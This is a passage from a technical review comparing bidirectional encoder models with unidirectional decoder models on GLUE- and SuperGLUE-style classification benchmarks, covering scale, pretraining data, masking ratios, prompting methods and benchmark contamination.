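| English, 1B | 54.77 | 52.93 | 57.56 |

The encoder also leads by 1.0 to 2.4 points on the classification tests. This seems to conflict with the learning curves of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, in which CLM was six points ahead after 12 billion tokens, but those curves come from checkpoints in the middle of a longer run, and the tasks and architectures differ. Okada and colleagues' encoder and decoder designs also differ in some details of attention, although decoders built like Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 all scored below the encoder.

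In the last column, a decoder of the same size pretrained on 500 to 1,000 times as much text beats the encoder in all four settings, so a difference in pretraining can easily hide the effect of direction. More text only partly explains the decoder's advantage, because a decoder pretrained on 100 billion tokens did about as well as another pretrained on 18 trillion. Okada and colleagues recommend using an existing pretrained model where one is available and choosing an encoder when training from scratch.

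Encoders eventually stop benefiting from more text. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) trained encoders with 150 million and 1.3 billion weights on 8.8 trillion tokens. GLUE scores levelled off after 1 to 2 trillion tokens, although the pretraining loss continued to fall. The smaller Ettin encoders, trained on 2 trillion tokens, were therefore probably near their limit for that recipe.

Masking fewer tokens might raise the limit. Park and colleagues found that encoders trained to saturation score higher on GLUE with less masking, at every model size. In one comparison, 6% masking scored 89.5 and 30% masking scored 88.3. Earlier studies, including one by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, had found that larger models benefit from more masking. Park and colleagues attribute this to the earlier studies' training budgets of 10 to 100 billion tokens, at which a high ratio helps mainly by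 speeding up learning. Ettin's encoders used 30% masking for most of their training, so a lower ratio might have widened their lead over the decoders.

The same experiments are evidence against effective dimensionality as an explanation for GLUE scores, at least among encoders. Park and colleagues measured effective rank, which is closely related to the entropy version of effective dimensionality. It tended to rise with the masking ratio, while GLUE scores fell. When they added a penalty that spreads the vectors out, retrieval improved but the GLUE score dropped.

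If decoders continue to improve after encoders have levelled off, the gap could still close. Park and colleagues compared their 1.3-billion-parameter encoder with SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter decoder, at successive points in pretraining. They fine-tuned both to answer multiple-choice questions and tested them on six benchmarks. The encoder's accuracy levelled off, while the decoder's kept rising. The two models differ in size and training data, and developers mostly use these benchmarks for decoders, so the result may not carry over to GLUE. No published comparison follows a matched encoder and decoder on GLUE beyond 2 trillion training tokens.

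## Very large unidirectional models on the same tasks

The largest unidirectional and bidirectional models compared on GLUE-type tasks at equal size and data have 6.7 billion weights, and the unidirectional models in everyday use are probably far larger. The success of these larger models supports a practical argument that the gap between the two types no longer matters. One large unidirectional model can classify text, answer questions and write, without a separate fine-tuned copy for each task. As early as 2020, such a model outscored BERT-large on SuperGLUE with only 32 labelled examples of each task in its prompt. Nobody seems to have published a bidirectional encoder of comparable size, so anyone who wants the most capable model will choose a unidirectional one, even if an encoder of the same size trained on the same data would score higher.

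The reply is that scale compensates for the gap without removing it. If a unidirectional model needs ten times the weights or several hundred times the text to match an encoder, it is more expensive to train. The two positions are compatible, since one is about which model to use and the other is about what causes the difference in scores.

### GPT-3 on SuperGLUE

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, without changing any of them. BERT-large, by contrast, learned from the full SuperGLUE training sets, about 125,000 examples. These are the test scores, averaged where a task has two metrics:

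| Task | Question | BERT-large, fine-tuned | GPT-3, 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Which sentence is the likelier cause or effect? | 70.6 | 92.0 |
| ReCoRD | Which entity fills the blank? | 71.7 | 90.7 |
| WSC | Does the pronoun refer to this noun? | 64.6 | 80.1 |
| MultiRC | Which of these answers are correct? | 47.1 | 53.0 |
| BoolQ | Does the passage imply yes or no? | 77.4 | 76.4 |
| RTE | Does the first text entail the second? | 71.7 | 69.0 |
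| CB | Does the text entail the claim, contradict it, or neither? | 79.7 | 63.8 |
| WiC | Does the word have the same meaning in both sentences? | 69.6 | 49.4 |
| Average | | 69.0 | 71.8 |

GPT-3 gained most on COPA and ReCoRD, where choosing the option that makes the most probable text is a good strategy and close to its pretraining task. It did worst on WiC, where it scored no better than chance and rewording the prompt did not help.

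Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 was weak on several tasks that compare two texts, and suggested that this might be because it is not bidirectional. They also conjectured that a large bidirectional model would outperform GPT-3 if both were fine-tuned.

Other WiC results make direction a less likely cause. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *GPT Understands, Too*, and Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *UL2*, report development-set scores for both kinds of model:

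| Model | Attention over the input | Labelled examples | WiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | bidirectional | none | 50.0 |
| T5-XXL | bidirectional | none | 50.9 |
| PaLM, 540 billion weights | unidirectional | none | 59.1 |
| GPT-3 | unidirectional | 32 | 55.3 |
| ALBERT | bidirectional | 32 | 56.3 |
| PaLM, 8 billion weights | unidirectional | full training set | 73.4 |
| BERT-large | bidirectional | full training set | 74.9 |
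| T5, 11 billion weights | bidirectional | full training set | 77.3 |
| PaLM, 540 billion weights | unidirectional | full training set | 78.8 |

Bidirectional models also score close to chance with few or no examples, and every model does much better with the full training set. The near-chance score therefore mostly reflects how hard this task is to learn from a prompt. Even PaLM 2-L, a later Google model, reached only 66.8 with one example, according to the OpenCodePapers leaderboard *word sense disambiguation on words in context*.

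Results from ALBERT, a BERT-style encoder far smaller than GPT-3, also support the reply. With 32 training examples per task, ALBERT outscored GPT-3 on six of the seven SuperGLUE tasks that Liu and colleagues tested. But they updated ALBERT's weights on those examples, so the models differed in how they learned the tasks as well as in direction.

### Asking the question in the form of a blank

Liu and colleagues rewrote each task as text with a blank for the model to fill, so that they could use the output layer from pretraining as the classifier instead of adding a new one. An RTE prompt might contain the premise, then the hypothesis, then "true or false? answer:" and a blank.

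Their method, P-tuning, replaces most of the prompt's wording with trainable vectors. The model's input becomes

$$h_0,\dots,h_i,\ \mathbf{e}(\mathbf{x}),\ h_{i+1},\dots,h_m,\ \mathbf{e}(\mathbf{y})$$

where $\mathbf{e}(\mathbf{x})$ stands for the usual input vectors of the text and $\mathbf{e}(\mathbf{y})$ for that of the blank. The vectors $h_0$ to $h_m$ need not correspond to any real word. On SuperGLUE, training adjusts them together with the model's own weights. These are the averages on seven development sets:

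| Model | Weights (millions) | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a hand-written prompt | P-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109 | 66.2 | 67.1 | 68.4 |
| GPT-2 base | 117 | 63.0 | 70.2 | 70.4 |
| BERT-large | 335 | 72.5 | 73.1 | 74.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 | 63.1 | 74.9 | 75.6 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, BERT leads GPT-2 by 3.2 points at the smaller size and 9.4 at the larger, but with P-tuning, GPT-2 leads by 2.0 and 1.0. A hand-written prompt already provides 7.2 of GPT-2 base's 7.4-point gain and 11.8 of GPT-2 medium's 12.5, although Liu and colleagues credit the learned prompt. Most of the gain therefore came from presenting the task as a blank to fill, which helped GPT-2 much more than BERT. The usual GLUE procedure, which adds a new classifier, may therefore underrate unidirectional models.

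The results are weaker evidence that GPT-2 is better. GPT-2 medium leads by one point, but without MultiRC, BERT-large leads by about 0.6 points. Several of the other datasets are tiny. CB, for example, has 250 training examples and 56 development examples, and GPT-2 medium's accuracy on it rose from 73.2 to 96.4 with the hand-written prompt. On WiC, which has over 5,000 training examples, GPT-2 medium with P-tuning is 5.5 points behind the best BERT-large result.

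### Fine-tuned PaLM and T5

PaLM, a family of unidirectional Google models from 2022, makes it possible to follow fine-tuned decoders to a much larger size. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues compare them on SuperGLUE with encoder-decoders, which process the input bidirectionally:

| Model | Attention over the input | Weights (billions) | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | unidirectional | 8 | 83.4 |
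| PaLM | unidirectional | 62 | 89.2 |
| T5 | bidirectional | 11 | 89.9 |
| UL2 | bidirectional | 20 | 90.7 |
| PaLM | unidirectional | 540 | 92.6 |
| ST-MoE | bidirectional | 269 | 93.2 |

PaLM with 62 billion weights scores slightly lower than T5 with 11 billion. It also needs roughly 11 times as much computation per token, because an encoder-decoder like T5 needs only about as much as a decoder-only model with half its weights, as Yi Tay explains in *What happened to BERT & T5?* (2024). ST-MoE scores higher than the largest PaLM, although it uses only some of its weights for each token and needs about as much computation as an ordinary 32-billion-weight model.

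These results are the best support for the reply at large scale, but T5 had advantages unrelated to direction. Its pretraining included labelled examples from GLUE and SuperGLUE, and its main objective was denoising. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) gave PaLM a little extra training on a mixture that included denoising. This raised its SuperGLUE average from 83.4 to 86.1 at 8 billion weights and from 89.5 to 91.4 at 62 billion, enough to pass T5 at the larger size. *Towards Better Few-Shot and Finetuning Performance with Forgetful Causal Language Models* (2022) also raised the score of a PaLM-style model with 8 billion weights, from 80.7 to 83.1, by changing its causal objective.

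### More text at the same size

More pretraining text can reverse the gap without any increase in size. Okada and colleagues fine-tuned their models on several English tasks before turning them into embedding models, and kept the causal mask for the decoders. These are the scores at a billion weights:

| Task | Encoder, 20 billion tokens | Decoder, 20 billion tokens | Decoder, 10 trillion tokens |
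|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 82.1 | 75.4 | 87.6 |
| STS-B | 84.0 | 76.2 | 90.2 |
| CoLA | 49.3 | 22.3 | 52.9 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 87.1 | 68.3 | 88.6 |

When both models train on the same amount of text, the encoder leads on all four tasks. The decoder trained on 500 times as much text beats the encoder on all four, but by only 1.5 points on SQuAD. On the Japanese equivalent of SQuAD, the encoder stays ahead, 75.2 to 73.2. Missing right-hand context should do the most harm when a model has to mark an answer in a passage, so it makes sense that extra text compensates for it least there.

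Encoders also benefit from more text. Weller and colleagues' billion-parameter encoder, pretrained on 667 billion tokens, scored 91.8 on MNLI, while the decoder pretrained on 10 trillion tokens scored 87.6. The two studies fine-tuned differently, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but the four-point gap suggests the decoder's win depended on comparing it with an undertrained encoder.

### Current decoders on classification

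On GLUE, recent decoders need several times as many weights as older bidirectional models to reach similar scores. In the comparison by Suganthan and colleagues, a T5 encoder with 350 million weights averages 88.2, and Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights and a causal mask averages 88.6. BERT-large, which is also bidirectional and has 334 million weights, averages 85.3, so something other than bidirectional attention accounts for much of the T5 encoder's score.

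On seven SuperGLUE tasks, the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 averages 90.8 even with its causal mask removed, compared with 91.4 for T5. Suganthan and colleagues list that T5 model at 6.5 billion weights, the size of the encoder alone, but all seven scores match those in the UL2 paper for the full 11-billion-weight T5. The T5 model was therefore probably larger than Gemma 2.

Many users now skip fine-tuning and simply prompt a large model. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received either no examples or a few. The scores are F1, and the costs are for a million requests at January 2026 prices:

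| Dataset | Best encoder | Best prompted model | Cost, encoders | Cost, prompted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (short film-review phrases) | 94.42 | 94.41 | $5–8 | $192–600 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 94.84 | 96.48 | $12–33 | $843–2,120 |
| AG News (4 news topics) | 94.63 | 91.35 | $6–10 | $276–1,272 |
| DBPedia (14 categories) | 99.40 | 98.83 | $7–11 | $463–2,702 |

The encoders are clearly more accurate on AG News, and the prompted models are clearly more accurate on IMDB. The encoders are always far cheaper, though these costs exclude labelling the 25,000 to 560,000 training examples. Developers have since released stronger models than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the accuracy figures are somewhat dated.

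The SST-2 comparison also favours the encoders. The three parts of Valdes Gonzalez's dataset total 67,349 examples, exactly the size of SST-2's official training set. That set contains many phrases cut from the same sentences, so a fine-tuned model could have trained on one part of a sentence and been tested on another.

### Embedding models with the mask removed

Large decoders have also done well on text-embedding benchmarks, especially MTEB, which *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes as the de facto reference leaderboard. Their developers often remove the causal mask first, as NVIDIA did for NV-Embed, which led MTEB for parts of 2024. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which introduces models for finding pages of visual documents, calls removing the mask common practice and reports substantial gains from it on two base models.

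Bidirectional attention is not required for a high rank, however. Alibaba's Qwen3 Embedding came first on the multilingual version of MTEB in June 2025 with a causal mask and last-token pooling. A decoder-based model's high rank is therefore evidence that unidirectional pretraining works in most cases, but it is evidence for unidirectional attention only if the model kept its causal mask.

Okada and colleagues tracked how decoders change during embedding training once the causal mask is removed. They measured the share of attention that goes to later tokens, which would be 0.5 if attention were even. In the billion-weight decoder pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, the correlation with human similarity scores rose from 0.39 to 0.84 in the first 100 steps. The share of attention to later tokens was still 0.39 at that point and took about 3,000 steps to reach 0.62. Most of the improvement therefore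 came before the model had finished adjusting its attention, which suggests that it already had useful features from pretraining.

### Why these comparisons cannot isolate direction

The models in nearly all of these comparisons differ in size and pretraining data, and either difference can affect scores by more than the few points that separate matched models. Instruction training is another difference, and it raised the causal 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's SuperGLUE score by more than ten points. Instruction data often includes examples from GLUE-type datasets, so a prompted model may already have been trained on the task.

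Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This gives them more computation and, if they restate the question, a second copy of it to use. Writing out reasoning can raise or lower scores substantially. When Tay, Dehghani and colleagues tested UL2, it raised accuracy on an easy science exam from 32.2 to 61.6 but lowered it on another question set from 59.0 to 53.3. Valdes Gonzalez avoided this effect by limiting answers to a label of one to five tokens.

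A large model's pretraining text may also contain the test items. Brown and colleagues tried to remove such overlaps for GPT-3, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They rescored each benchmark without any example that shared a run of 13 words with the training text. A quarter of the benchmarks had over half of their examples flagged, yet most scores barely changed. One exception was a set of Winograd pronoun problems, similar to WSC, where accuracy fell by 2.6 points without the flagged items. The training text contained 132 of these problems. Outsiders cannot repeat this check on models whose training data is secret. That data could include the labels of GLUE's development sets, which have been public for years.

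Finally, the scores are so close to their ceiling that these benchmarks could easily fail to show a real difference between two very large models. On SST-2, the five largest models that Suganthan and colleagues compare score between 96.7 and 97.2, a difference of about four sentences in a development set of 872. On SuperGLUE, ST-MoE and the largest PaLM tie on four of the eight tasks, three of them at 100. Nearly half of ST-MoE's remaining advantage comes from WiC, where it leads by 2.2 points.

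### Tay's scale argument

Tay, who led the work on UL2, argues that bidirectional attention greatly helps small models but that large ones can usually do without it, and adds that the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Tay reasons that bidirectional attention builds in a useful assumption about how to process text, and that such assumptions can matter less when a model is trained with more computation.

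In Tay's account, BERT-style models stayed small for other reasons. Developers wanted one model for every task, and BERT needs a separate classifier for each. With denoising, the model also learns from only a fraction of the tokens. Another obstacle is generating text, since *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) points out that a bidirectional model has to recompute the whole sequence for each new token, which can change every vector. A causal mask leaves earlier vectors unchanged, so the model can store their keys and values and reuse them. None of these reasons implies that a very large encoder would do badly on GLUE.

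In the matched models of Artetxe and colleagues, the lead of the bidirectional MLM model grows with size instead of declining as Tay describes. It makes 5% fewer errors than the CLM model at 125 million weights, 19% fewer at 1.3 billion and 21% fewer at 6.7 billion. Much of that lead comes from two small tasks, and the two models differ in training objective as well as attention mask. The Ettin models fit Tay's argument better, since the encoder's lead on MNLI shrinks at a billion weights, but the models of that size also had less training.

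Gemma 2 is the best evidence for Tay's view, because removing its mask during fine-tuning added only half a point with last-token pooling. However, that experiment tested changing the mask after pretraining, not pretraining with a different one. The mask mattered more when Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues trained Gemma-based models much further with each type of mask.

Tay's claim may still be true of models with tens or hundreds of billions of weights, since nobody has published a matched comparison at that scale. PaLM's results suggest that the claim would hold only for very large models, because the 62-billion-weight PaLM still trailed a much smaller T5, although T5's other advantages may explain that. Testing the claim would require a matched pair of models at that scale and tasks hard enough to reveal a difference between them.
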